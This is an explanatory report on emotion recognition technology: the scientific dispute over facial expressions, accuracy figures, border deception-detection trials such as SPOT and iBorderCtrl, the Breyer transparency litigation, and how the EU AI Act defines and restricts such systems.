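# Emotion Recognition Technology under the EU AI Act and National Law, and the Gaps in Policing, Border Control and Security

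## What is emotion recognition technology, and how does the EU AI Act work?

Emotion recognition technology is software that infers what a person feels, or sometimes what they intend, from signals such as facial movement, tone of voice, gaze, gait or heart rate. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1990s, and companies sell it for market research, call centres, driver monitoring and job interviews. Some border agencies have tried it on travellers. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether such signals reveal emotions well enough for the technology to work. The main EU law on the subject is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that bans certain uses of artificial intelligence and sets conditions on others.

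### How a system gets from a signal to a label

RIOT is an interactive film whose plot changes based on the viewer's facial expression. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt its software and documented each step in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A webcam captures the face, and a neural network turns the pixels into features, which are numbers describing edges, shapes and how they fit together. The network then uses these features to compute a score for each of four labels (anger, fear, calm and surprise), and the highest score decides the output. To train the network to link features to labels, the researchers used 23,630 photographs already labelled by emotion, plus altered copies, and adjusted some 300,000 internal parameters until the outputs matched the labels reasonably often.

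A security product would usually raise an alert when a score passes a set threshold, such as 80% for anger. A lower threshold catches more angry people but also flags more calm ones, so whoever sets it must choose between more missed cases and more false alarms. Users of commercial products generally cannot see the threshold, which *The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026) criticises in describing an artwork built to expose it.

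The score is also not the probability that the person is angry. The first version of the RIOT model picked the right label 54% of the time, but its typical confidence was about 27%, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing among four labels. After retraining, accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%. If 79% is an average over all predictions, the model's confidence is now 11 points higher than its accuracy.

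Many face systems first detect muscle movements and then infer an emotion from them. The Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, gives a number to each visible muscle movement. Action unit 6 is a raised cheek and action unit 12 a pulled-up lip corner, and software that detects both will typically output "happy". Voice systems analyse short stretches of audio, using pitch, loudness and rhythm or features that a speech model has learned. Gait systems track the joints over time, and systems that use heart rate measure it with a sensor or from slight colour changes in video of the skin. Some systems rate valence, from negative to positive, and activation, from calm to excited, instead of choosing one emotion word.

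### What it is not

FaceReader, made by the Dutch company Noldus, is a typical emotion recognition program. *Overconfident, but angry at least*, a study that used FaceReader, reports that the program gives each frame percentage scores for joy, fear, anger, sadness, surprise and disgust.

Deception detection goes a step further and infers from signs of strain that someone is lying. iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project, scored travellers' faces for deception while an on-screen border guard questioned them.

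Facial identification is used to establish who somebody is. When police compare a CCTV still with a watchlist, the software computes a similarity score for each pair of faces and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains that using a single threshold for everyone can produce different error rates for different demographic groups. But each answer can at least be checked, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't.

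The AI Act ties its definition of emotion recognition to biometric data, so it excludes most sentiment analysis programs that work only on text, such as one that labels a social media post as joyful. In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) questions whether the type of input should matter this much, using the example of an employer who receives a score marking an applicant as emotionally unstable. The applicant faces the same problem whether the score came from brain signals or old posts, but the law may treat the two cases differently.

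Researchers who study text distinguish between the emotion a writer experiences, the emotion the writer expresses and the emotion a reader perceives. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) describes this distinction and notes that earlier studies used labels supplied by third-party readers. Most face and voice datasets also use third-party labels. These labels record the emotion an annotator perceived, so a model trained on them learns to predict annotators' judgments. Whether it also predicts what people feel depends on how closely their expressions match their feelings.

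### The scientific dispute

Basic emotion theory holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic facial expression that people everywhere produce and recognise. The best-known support comes from Ekman's work in Papua New Guinea around 1970. He asked members of a remote community to show how their faces would look in various situations, such as the death of a child, and Americans then judged the recordings. The recent review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes the Americans' accuracy as high, but the results were mixed. With six answers to choose from, 73% of judgments were right for happiness and 51% for anger, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. The results for surprise and fear were no better than guessing.

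Those figures appear in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the most thorough review of the question. The review begins by explaining that inferring anger from a scowl requires knowing how often people who scowl are angry, whereas experiments mostly measure how often angry people scowl. These rates can be very different. Suppose 200 people in a crowd of 10,000 are angry, 20% of them scowl, and 5% of everyone else scowls because they are concentrating or squinting. Then 40 angry people and 490 others scowl, so a system that treats every scowl as anger would be wrong in more than nine in ten of its alerts.

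Barrett and colleagues therefore looked for three things.

- **Reliability** means that people in a given emotional state usually make the predicted face. They cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the predicted configuration appeared on average in 19% of emotional episodes. The average correlation between the intensity of the face and the measure of emotion was 0.32. That beats chance, but people mostly did something else with their faces.
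- **Specificity** means that they do not make the same face in other states. Most studies never reported how often this happened, so the false-alarm rate is largely unknown. There are some bad signs. People can produce the "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and supposedly marks real happiness, when they are not happy. Among winning judo fighters, contact with an audience predicted that smile better than happiness did.
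- **Generalisability** means that the pattern holds across situations and cultures. Here they could not find a single study that systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies.

They concluded that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl alone, and that this kind of software detects facial movements, not emotions. They saw the same dependence on context in heart rate and skin conductance, so adding a pulse sensor does not obviously solve the problem.

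In a later meta-analysis, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that full expressions co-occurred with their predicted emotions at an average effect size of only 0.13, and concluded that there was no meaningful link. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) argues that the same data show an association larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects in personality and social psychology. Its point about the size of the effect is fair, but an effect that is large by the standards of psychology can still be far too weak for a decision about one person. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation.

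A better defence is that the old theory used too few categories and looked only at faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people reacting in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished what they felt. *More than just smiling* studied 22 positive emotions and found 13 facial patterns, each specific to one emotion or a pair, though five emotions had no pattern. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who still defend basic emotion theory, accept in Emotion Researcher's *Debate* that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also look to voice, gaze, touch and posture. This makes it plausible that a system with several signals and some knowledge of the situation could do better than a face classifier, but these findings offer little support for a product that assigns one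 of six emotion labels based on a face alone.

### Accuracy outside the laboratory

Vendors can point to high scores, such as FaceReader's 88% on standard picture sets. However, the people in these sets are usually posing. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that posed faces cannot test accuracy at all, because there is no inner emotion for the answer to match. A high score on posed faces shows that the software's answers match the expressions people were told to make.

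Spontaneous expressions are harder to classify. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025) reports that software typically classifies 50 to 70% of them correctly. Human observers manage 15 to 65%, so the software is often no worse than a person, which is a modest argument in its favour. The training data may be part of the problem. For *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025), Khan and Stinson sampled two leading collections of supposedly natural photographs and judged 46.5% of the expressions in one and 35.3% in the other to be posed. These shares are rough because they had to rely on clues such as studio lighting and plain backgrounds.

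Results for speech look similar when the right measure is used. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro-F1 just above 0.4, which beat more than 95% of submissions to a 2025 competition on sorting emotional speech from podcasts into eight emotion classes. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones. Accuracy alone can make a system look much better than it is. On data from the same competition, one model in *Lessons Learnt* (2025) had an accuracy of 60.5% but a macro-F1 of 0.355. The same problem appears in *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (Yeung, He and colleagues, 2026), which used recordings of real patients. Of the reference labels, 58.5% were "neutral", so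 a program that always answered "neutral" would have been 58.5% accurate without detecting any emotion.

All of these scores measure agreement with observers, or something close to it. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested voice and language models against speakers' own reports, using a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On unscripted monologues, the audio model scored 0.48 for activation against observers' labels but 0.03 against the speakers' own. Agreement with speakers was higher for valence, at around 0.3 for most models, and one language model reached 0.8 when speakers were discussing something of great personal significance. That last result needs replication, because the same model also judged how significant each passage was, with a light manual check. The models could not predict speakers' own ratings of activation,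 which is probably the scale closest to what a border officer would call nervousness.

General-purpose AI models have made emotion recognition somewhat more accurate, mainly because they analyse the whole scene. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 with an older face classifier on videos of people working alongside a robot. Gemini's descriptions were closer to those of human observers, while the classifier tended to assign negative emotions to people whom observers saw as concentrating or content. Most of Gemini's gain came from naming the objects in the scene. When it had to answer with a single emotion word, its advantage on that word was not statistically significant. On *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of emotions expressed in video, the two best models scored about 62%. One was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since superseded.

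### Who gets misread

Error rates also vary with a person's race and age. Khan and Stinson ran two face models on a large set of photographs balanced by race and examined the faces that the models labelled with a negative emotion, such as anger or sadness. Among white people with such a label, 23.4% were smiling, compared with 33% of Black people, 35.6% of East Asian people and 37.7% of Southeast Asian people. The gap was wider for neutral faces, at 32.7% for white people and 51.2% for Black people. The retrained RIOT model performed worst on age, with 46% accuracy for people over 70 and at least 68% for everyone younger. Its developers did not correct this, partly because older people were not the installation's main audience.

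Some accuracy gaps have causes other than skin colour. In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026), five models mistook children's fearful faces for surprised ones 56% of the time and identified them correctly 38% of the time. The models were about as accurate for Black children as for white children. Errors were concentrated among faces with open mouths and South Asian children, and the suggested cause is that the training data came from adults and included few similar faces. Autistic people may face a related problem, since *Mismatching Expressions* found that they move their faces differently from non-autistic people when expressing the same emotions. An agency therefore can't assume that a system that passed a fairness test on one population will be fair to the people the agency uses it on.

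### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 prohibits some practices, including emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Annex III lists high-risk systems, which are legal but must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Emotion recognition is on that list, and Autischer and colleagues read the entry as covering even their art installation. Article 50 adds transparency duties, which can apply on top of the high-risk rules. People exposed to an emotion recognition system must generally be told that it is running. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces few obligations.

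The Act calls a company that develops and sells a system the provider, and a border force that uses it the deployer. A border force that builds its own system is both. The provider has most of the technical duties, including the conformity assessment, a check before use that the system meets the requirements. A national market surveillance authority enforces the rules. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for these systems to 2 December 2027.

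The Act's articles and annexes are binding law in every member state. The European Commission also publishes guidelines on how it interprets them, notably the Prohibition Guidelines of February 2025 and the Draft High-Risk Guidelines of 19 May 2026. Regulators will probably follow these guidelines, but they do not bind courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means. Judges could therefore still change a boundary that rests on an example in the guidelines rather than on an article.

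## What happened when police and border agencies tried it?

Of the best-known border and airport programmes, only SPOT went into routine use on a large scale. In SPOT, American airport officers watched passengers for signs of stress, without software. AVATAR, an interviewing kiosk from Arizona, and iBorderCtrl, an EU project built on a similar idea, got as far as field trials.

### SPOT in American airports

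The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States, began testing a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques in October 2003. Its behaviour detection officers looked for signs of stress, fear or deception. They referred passengers who met certain criteria to extra screening, and called the police if more signs appeared or a document looked forged. TSA introduced the programme at 42 airports in fiscal year 2007. By fiscal year 2012 it had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports, and by late 2013 it had spent about $900 million on the programme.

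These figures come from *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. The auditors noted that TSA's early pilot had tested whether officers could run the programme at an airport, not whether it caught anyone. They also reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies from 60 years, and concluded that people who judge deception from behaviour do as well as chance or slightly better. Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program Only Slightly More Accurate* (2013) gives the figure as 54%, against 50% for chance. It also quotes a 2008 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, which found no scientific evidence that signs of fear or nervousness can reveal a person's intentions.

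A defender of SPOT could argue that laboratory findings don't carry over to airports because people lying in a laboratory have little at stake. The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, tested the programme at airports by comparing passengers chosen by SPOT with passengers chosen at random. Its April 2011 study found that SPOT identified substantially more "high-risk" passengers, such as people with fraudulent documents, than random selection did.

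Comparing passengers selected by SPOT with passengers selected at random was the right approach, but the department did it badly. The officers knew which passengers SPOT had selected, so they may have examined those passengers more closely, and some officers may not have followed the procedure for random selection. The study also started with 24 airports in December 2009, and 18 of the final 43 joined more than seven months later, so differences between seasons and airports could have distorted the result. The department considered these limitations minimal, but GAO called the results inconclusive.

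GAO also found that referral rates varied significantly across airports, and 21 of the 25 officers it interviewed said some of the indicators were subjective. GAO recommended that TSA limit funding until TSA had scientific evidence. The department disagreed, partly because it disputed GAO's analysis of the indicators, so GAO asked Congress to consider the lack of evidence. In a 2017 follow-up, GAO found valid evidence for only 8 of the 36 indicators on TSA's revised list. By then TSA was moving its specialist officers into ordinary screening work.

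### AVATAR and the case for automation

One reason to use a machine is that officers disagree with each other. In *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018) argue that human observers get tired and reach different conclusions about the same behaviour. Software applies the same rule to everyone, but this helps only if the rule works.

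The University of Arizona's AVATAR was an early attempt. An animated face on a kiosk asks questions while sensors record the traveller's voice, eyes and body. US border officials tried it in the early 2010s at Nogales, Arizona, on people applying to a trusted-traveller scheme, and a European field test followed at Bucharest airport in 2013. Neither trial led to routine use.

A basic weakness of field trials like these is that nobody knows for certain which applicants lied. Laboratory studies avoid this problem by telling participants what to do. In *Embodied Conversational Agent-Based Deception Detection*, Elkins, Proudfoot and colleagues had some participants commit a mock crime before an automated interview. Skin sensors confirmed that people were aroused during the interviews. But an innocent person may also be aroused under questioning, and O'Shea and colleagues say that systems of this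 kind tend to measure arousal as a proxy for deception.

### How iBorderCtrl worked

The EU spent considerably more on its own version. According to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*, the project ran from September 2016 to August 2019 on a budget of €4,501,877.50, all from the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme. European Dynamics, an IT company, led the 13 partners, which included Manchester Metropolitan University and the police or border guards of Hungary, Latvia and Poland.

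The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes the procedure. Before the trip, the traveller uploaded a picture of their passport and answered questions from a computer-generated guard in a navy-blue uniform while a webcam filmed their face. The system then issued a QR code. At the border, a guard scanned the code, took fingerprints, checked the traveller's face against the passport and saw a score out of 100 for truthfulness. *i-BORDER Ctrl*, a description by KEMEA, a Greek partner, also mentions real-time lie detection during an officer's interview.

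The lie detector was Silent Talker, which researchers in Manchester had been developing since the early 2000s. In the version that O’Shea and colleagues tested, one set of neural networks finds the head and eyes in each video frame. Another set determines their state, such as whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed. The software follows 38 of these channels and summarises each second of video as one list of numbers. A final network then gives that second a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for a whole answer is the average over its usable seconds:

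D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Here d₁ to dₙ are the scores for the individual seconds. An answer counts as truthful if D is −0.05 or lower, deceptive if D is +0.05 or higher, and "unknown" in between. On a scale that spans two points, a shift of 0.1 can change an answer's classification from truthful to deceptive.

Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation who has advised British police on interviewing, told The Intercept that the project was "not credible", because no evidence shows that tiny facial movements are an accurate measure of lying. O'Shea and colleagues partly agree. They say that no single movement shows that someone is lying, and they don't regard the research on micro-expressions (very brief flashes of emotion on the face) as persuasive evidence for use at borders. They reply that Silent Talker learns combinations of movements from examples, so it does not need a correct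 theory of how liars behave. This is reasonable, but it means that the case for Silent Talker depends almost entirely on its test results.

### The laboratory tests

For the 2018 test, 32 people packed a suitcase and then answered 13 questions about themselves and its contents. Fifteen of them used their own identities and told the truth. The other 17 each received a false name, a short life story and an invented relative. An accomplice also hid a forbidden item in their luggage, either a packet of seeds, soap powder used as fake drugs or a test tube used as a fake biohazard. The avatar was still unfinished, so participants saw a picture of a guard and heard a synthetic voice while a hidden researcher clicked through the questions.

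In the first analysis the software was right about 97% of the time, but it had trained on other seconds from the same interviews, so it already had examples of how each person behaved when lying or telling the truth. The researchers then trained it on 30 participants and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one deceptive. Over nine such runs, average accuracy fell to 75.55% for truthful participants and 73.66% for deceptive ones. These figures appear to be the share of answers classified correctly, rather than of people.

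Accuracy varied widely between individuals, from 38% to 100% among truthful participants, and was only 10% for one liar. With nine tests in each group, one or two unusual people could move a group's average by several points. The researchers also set the cut-offs by hand using data from the same experiment, which may have made the results look better than they would be elsewhere. They acknowledged that they had too little data and an unbalanced sample, with only three women among the truthful participants.

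The liars had also just memorised a new identity, while everyone else gave their own name and date of birth. The software may therefore have learned to recognise people recalling unfamiliar facts rather than lying. A smuggler with a genuine passport would answer most of the 13 questions truthfully.

Silent Talker's publicity was more optimistic. Imperial College London's *Artificial intelligence lie detector developed by Imperial alumnus* gives an accuracy of 87%, the top of the 74–87% range from the early experiments, though O'Shea says in it that the system is not infallible. Before the pilots, the scientists hoped to reach 85%, according to DIGIT.

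A larger study, *Deception in the eyes of deceiver* (Khan, Crockett and colleagues, 2021), was published after the project had ended. It used a similar role-play with 100 people and again tested the software on participants who were not in its training data. The best model was 78% accurate, correctly classifying 72% of deceptive material and 84% of truthful material. This is better evidence than the first test, but accuracy was measured on one-second segments of video, and the participants were still volunteers playing a role.

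### The border pilots

Novara Media's *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe* (2019) reports that for nine months travellers could choose to take the interview at the Hungary–Serbia, Latvia–Russia and Greece–North Macedonia borders. The official summary, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, says the pilots took place in three countries and two phases and produced "some very interesting and promising results". It does not give an accuracy rate or the number of travellers.

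Who took part in the pilots is also disputed. The Research Executive Agency (REA), the EU body that funded the project, argued in the EU General Court that only border guards and project staff could join. Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights campaigner who was suing for the project's documents, submitted web pages to rebut this. The court's judgment, *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), records both positions. The Intercept's reporter, who took part, was neither a border guard nor a member of the project staff.

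She took the test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary and answered all 16 questions honestly. The system marked four answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian police officer told her the result pointed to further checks, but the police did not carry them out. She saw the result only after filing a data access request.

One case cannot establish an error rate, but hers is consistent with the laboratory test, where the software also misjudged about a quarter of truthful answers. If such errors were independent, only about 1% of honest travellers would get through 16 questions without one (0.75 to the power of 16). But the errors seem to cluster in certain people, since three of the nine truthful tests in the laboratory had none while others had many. More than 1% of honest travellers would then pass without an error, but some would probably fail every time they travelled.

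Giovanni Buttarelli, then the EU's data protection supervisor, worried that the system might discriminate by ethnic origin. The project replied on its website that discrimination could not occur because the test was voluntary. But consenting to a test does not make it equally accurate for everyone. The trial was also meant to explore a system for wider use. O'Shea and colleagues wrote that travellers who pre-registered in the final version "will be required" to do the interview, subject to their consent.

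iBorderCtrl ended in August 2019 and never became an operational border system. REA said that the project had not aimed to build a working product for real customers. Some of the partners did promote it to possible users, however. *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) describes a project document that Breyer had managed to read beneath its redactions. According to this document, European Dynamics had presented the results at Frontex, the EU's border agency, and other partners planned to show their parts of the system to national border authorities.

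### The Breyer litigation

On 5 November 2018, before he became a Member of the European Parliament, Breyer asked for the documents on the authorisation of iBorderCtrl and those the project had produced. REA listed 15 project documents, one of which was already public. It released parts of three more and refused the other 11, including the ethics adviser's first report, a paper on profiling and stigmatisation, a review of the legal position across the EU and the progress reports.

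REA relied on the exception for commercial interests in Regulation 1049/2001, the EU law on public access to documents. It argued that disclosure could let competitors copy the partners' methods or anticipate their bids, and could damage the partners' reputations. Breyer sued in March 2019 (case T-158/19).

The EU General Court gave him a partial victory on 15 December 2021. REA had never decided on the authorisation documents, so the court annulled its decision on that point. The judges also held that a "confidential" label agreed between the funder and the partners is a sign that a document is sensitive, but does not justify secrecy by itself. REA still had to examine each document's contents.

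The court held that REA could withhold the parts of the ethics and legal reports that applied legal and ethical rules to iBorderCtrl's own tools, because they could reveal the partners' know-how. This protection did not extend to summaries of border policy and the general law, which often came from public websites. The court also rejected the argument about reputation, because the fact that such a system raises ethical concerns is not a trade secret. REA had refused to release one document on the ground that it contained ethical and legal assessments, but it contained the ethics adviser's CV and letter of acceptance.

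The ruling entitled Breyer to see more of the content of nine documents. The refusal stood for five others, a quality management plan and four progress reports. The progress reports described the technical work, so they may contain results that the official summary left out.

Under the regulation, an overriding public interest can still defeat the commercial exception. Breyer argued that the public needed the information to debate the technology. According to *EU*, a statement by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, the General Court decided that the commercial harm outweighed this interest because the documents concerned early stages of the work. Breyer appealed, arguing that transparency should start in the research phase, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023 (C-135/22 P).

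Patrick Breyer's *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* gives his account of the result. He says that the judges saw no "special urgency" that would justify lifting the redactions. He also takes three principles from the judgment:

- Only the tools and technologies developed in a project can be trade secrets.
- Results are not secret merely because they are results.
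- The public can request documents while a project is still running.

Breyer, the claimant, published what he had obtained and said it proved that everyone involved knew the lie detector would be illegal and unethical to use. That is his own interpretation, but he has a good argument about timing. People can influence a technology most easily before an agency buys it, and that is when the courts gave commercial secrecy the most weight. REA feared that companies would avoid EU research if they risked losing their secrets. The General Court called this fear unfounded because the regulation already requires access to be balanced against the partners' legitimate interests.

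The grant agreement required confidentiality during the project's 36 months and for four years afterwards. By that count, the duty expired at the end of August 2023, about a week before the final judgment. Anyone can make a new request, and REA would have to consider whether the changed circumstances still justify a refusal. The commercial exception could still apply, but REA could no longer rely on the grant agreement.

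### Police stations, prisons and railways

Police and prison uses are harder to assess, because most accounts come from journalists or vendors and give no error rates. In 2021 a software engineer told the BBC's *Panorama* that he had installed emotion-detecting cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, China, and that the authorities had tested them on Uyghurs. The same year the Chinese company Taigusys told the *Guardian* that it had installed its systems in about 300 prisons and detention centres. Even if both accounts are accurate, neither shows that the software worked.

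*Wired* reported in 2024 that Network Rail, which runs Britain's main railway infrastructure, had trialled Amazon software that estimated passengers' age, gender and emotions from station camera images. Documents about the trial mentioned customer satisfaction and advertising as uses for this data.

### What 75% accuracy means at a border

Hardly anyone at a border crossing is likely to be telling a serious lie, so a tool with 75% accuracy would mostly flag truthful people. Suppose that 100,000 travellers take the interview, that 100 of them lie, and that the tool is right 75% of the time for liars and truthful people alike. It flags 75 of the liars and misses the other 25. It also flags a quarter of the 99,900 truthful travellers, which is 24,975 people. Only 0.3% of the 25,050 people flagged are lying.

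The table varies the accuracy and the number of liars. The second row uses the 85% accuracy the developers hoped for. The third uses the rates from the 2021 study, on the generous assumption that its results for classifying one-second clips would hold for classifying travellers.

| Accuracy | Liars per 100,000 | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Share of flagged people who lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
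| 75% | 100 | 75 | 24,975 | 0.3% |
| 85% | 100 | 85 | 14,985 | 0.6% |
| 72% for liars, 84% for truthful people | 100 | 72 | 15,984 | 0.4% |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 75% | 1,000 | 750 | 24,750 | 2.9% |
| 75% | 10,000 | 7,500 | 22,500 | 25% |

Even at 99% accuracy, about ten in eleven flags would be wrong. If the tool still caught 75 of 100 liars, it would have to clear more than 99.9% of truthful travellers for half of its flags to be right. A much larger share of flags would be right if officers used the same tool only on people they already had good reason to suspect, because more of those people would be lying. But iBorderCtrl's developers wanted to screen large numbers of ordinary travellers quickly. If each flag led to a five-minute check, 25,050 flags would take officers nearly 2,100 hours.

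The developers' main reply is that nobody should use the score alone. Khan and colleagues write that such a system should be used only with a human in the loop. They add that iBorderCtrl's overall risk assessment combined several tools, gave little weight to technically immature ones and left out results based on poor data. Silent Talker's inventors say in *Intelligent lie-detector*, an older Manchester Metropolitan University press release, that the system is good enough to prompt a change in questioning or a second interview.

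The arithmetic partly supports this reply. A flag from the 75%-accurate tool roughly triples the chance that a traveller is lying, from 0.1% to 0.3%. If officers have time to check 1,000 people, they would expect to find one liar by choosing at random and three by choosing from those flagged. That is a real gain if the tool is as accurate at a border as in the laboratory, but 997 of the 1,000 flagged travellers would still be truthful.

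Human review helps only if the officer has another way to find out the truth. An officer can examine a visa that may be forged, but a score of 48 gives the officer nothing to check. Giving the score little weight would reduce the harm from errors, but it would also weaken the case for filming and analysing every traveller's face. A fair test would send some flagged travellers and some randomly chosen ones to officers who don't know which are which, and compare what the officers find. iBorderCtrl's published results include no such comparison.

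## What does the AI Act count as emotion recognition, and where does it ban it?

SPOT would not count as emotion recognition under the AI Act, because officers watched people themselves, without software. iBorderCtrl probably would, because its software scored faces on video, and the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025, the Prohibition Guidelines) give lie detectors as an example of emotion recognition in policing. The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education does not apply to systems outside the definition, and the high-risk rules may not apply to them either.

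### What the definition requires

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as any AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The official text is on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

A system's purpose is the use its provider intends, and the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents all count as evidence. If a vendor advertises a camera as able to spot nervous passengers, then recognising emotions is one of its purposes, even if the manual never mentions emotions.

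It is less clear whether the Act's definition covers emotion recognition that is only a side feature of a product. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the example of software that transcribes meetings and can also infer how the speakers feel. The Act's definition of biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by their biometric data) exempts some features that are ancillary to another commercial service. Its definition of emotion recognition has no such exemption, which suggests that side features count.

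The European Commission goes further in a footnote, suggesting that the ability to infer emotions may alone be enough to ban a company from putting a product on the market. Taken literally, that could stop companies from selling offices a general-purpose model such as Gemini, which can describe a person's mood from a video. A court would probably want some sign that the provider intended the model to be used to infer emotions.

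According to the Commission, identifying an emotion means comparing a signal directly with an emotion already programmed into the system. Inferring one means deducing it by analysis, including with machine learning, as RIOT's neural network did. Either is enough, because the Act's definition reads "identifying or inferring", which the Prohibition Guidelines misquote as "identifying and inferring".

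Recital 18 lists eleven emotions, from happiness and anger to shame and amusement. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, and they help courts interpret the articles but are not rules themselves. The list leaves out fear and nervousness, which probably interest border agencies most. But it is open to other emotions, because the text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* introduces it with "such as". The Commission treats anxiety as an emotion, and it warns companies not to avoid the rules by calling anger an "angry attitude".

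Nobody has defined "intentions". The Future of Privacy Forum points out that none of the eleven examples is an intention and suggests that an intention must concern something the person may do in the future. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of examples, includes police body cameras that analyse gait, posture and faces to assess whether someone is likely to start a fight. The Commission counts these cameras as emotion recognition because they infer anger. It is odd that the Commission didn't also say they infer an intention to fight, since that is what a police officer would want to know.

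### Smiles, fatigue and crowds

Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition. It also excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, gestures and movements, such as a frown, a wave or a raised voice, unless someone uses them to identify or infer emotions. Software that detects a raised cheek and a pulled-up lip corner therefore meets the definition only if it also interprets them as an emotion, such as happiness.

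The exclusion gives vendors the option of selling software that only counts frowns and leaving customers to decide what the frowns mean. The definition applies if the vendor tells managers in its sales material that frowning cashiers are unhappy, because the purpose is then clear. If the vendor makes no such claim and a manager draws that conclusion alone, it is much less clear that the AI system has inferred anything.

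Whether the same measurements count as emotion recognition depends on what the software infers from them. In the examples on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, a car safety system that tracks posture, facial expressions, eye closure and gaze to detect drowsiness is not emotion recognition, but a games company's system that tracks the same four things to detect excitement or frustration is. The Future of Privacy Forum worries that this distinction will be hard to apply, because a tired or suffering face can look like an emotional one. The law also doesn't specify whether a mood counts as an emotion.

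Whether crowd monitoring counts as emotion recognition depends on whether the software analyses individuals. The European Commission says that a system infers emotions if it looks for many angry faces, but not if it measures the general noise and mood level at a station. The Commission's *Biometrics* page applies this to a concert venue that sends more guards to an area when the mood turns aggressive. The system counts as emotion recognition because its cameras screen individual faces and voices, even though the venue only wants to know about the crowd.

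### Why typing rhythm counts and typed words do not

Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data resulting from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Its two examples are facial images and fingerprints, and the European Commission adds gait, voice, eye movements, heartbeats, brain signals and keystrokes.

Keystrokes are on the list because people type in characteristic ways. Software can record how long someone holds each key and how quickly they press the next, much as gait software records how a person walks. Software that infers from these timings that the typist is upset counts as emotion recognition. Software that infers it from the text of the message does not, because the text is not biometric data.

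These are some of the cases in the Prohibition Guidelines:

| What the software does | Emotion recognition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counts a news presenter's smiles | No | It draws no conclusion about feelings |
| Concludes from a frown that an employee is angry with customers | Yes | It turns an expression into an emotion |
| Warns a tired pilot or driver | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Infers emotion from the way someone types | Yes | Keystroke patterns are biometric data |
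| Infers emotion from the wording of an article | No | Written text is not biometric data |
| Tracks where a student looks in an online exam | No | It infers no emotion |
| Tracks the student and also detects anxiety | Yes | Anxiety is an emotion |

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which data is biometric only if it allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. The Act leaves out that condition, and the European Commission concludes that each law keeps its own definition. But in Recital 14, the Act's drafters wrote that its definition should be interpreted "in light of" the GDPR's, and the Future of Privacy Forum accuses the Commission of disregarding this. If a court added the GDPR's condition, software that detects a person's mood but cannot identify the person would fall outside the Act's definition.

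The Commission has the better argument, because the legislators left the words about identification out of the article and a recital cannot add them. Recital 14 also lists emotion recognition and identification as separate uses of biometric data. Still, the data must be personal data, meaning it must relate to an identifiable person. A vendor whose camera deletes every image immediately might argue that it never holds personal data, though a recording of a face usually makes a person identifiable.

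### The case against the biometric limit, and for it

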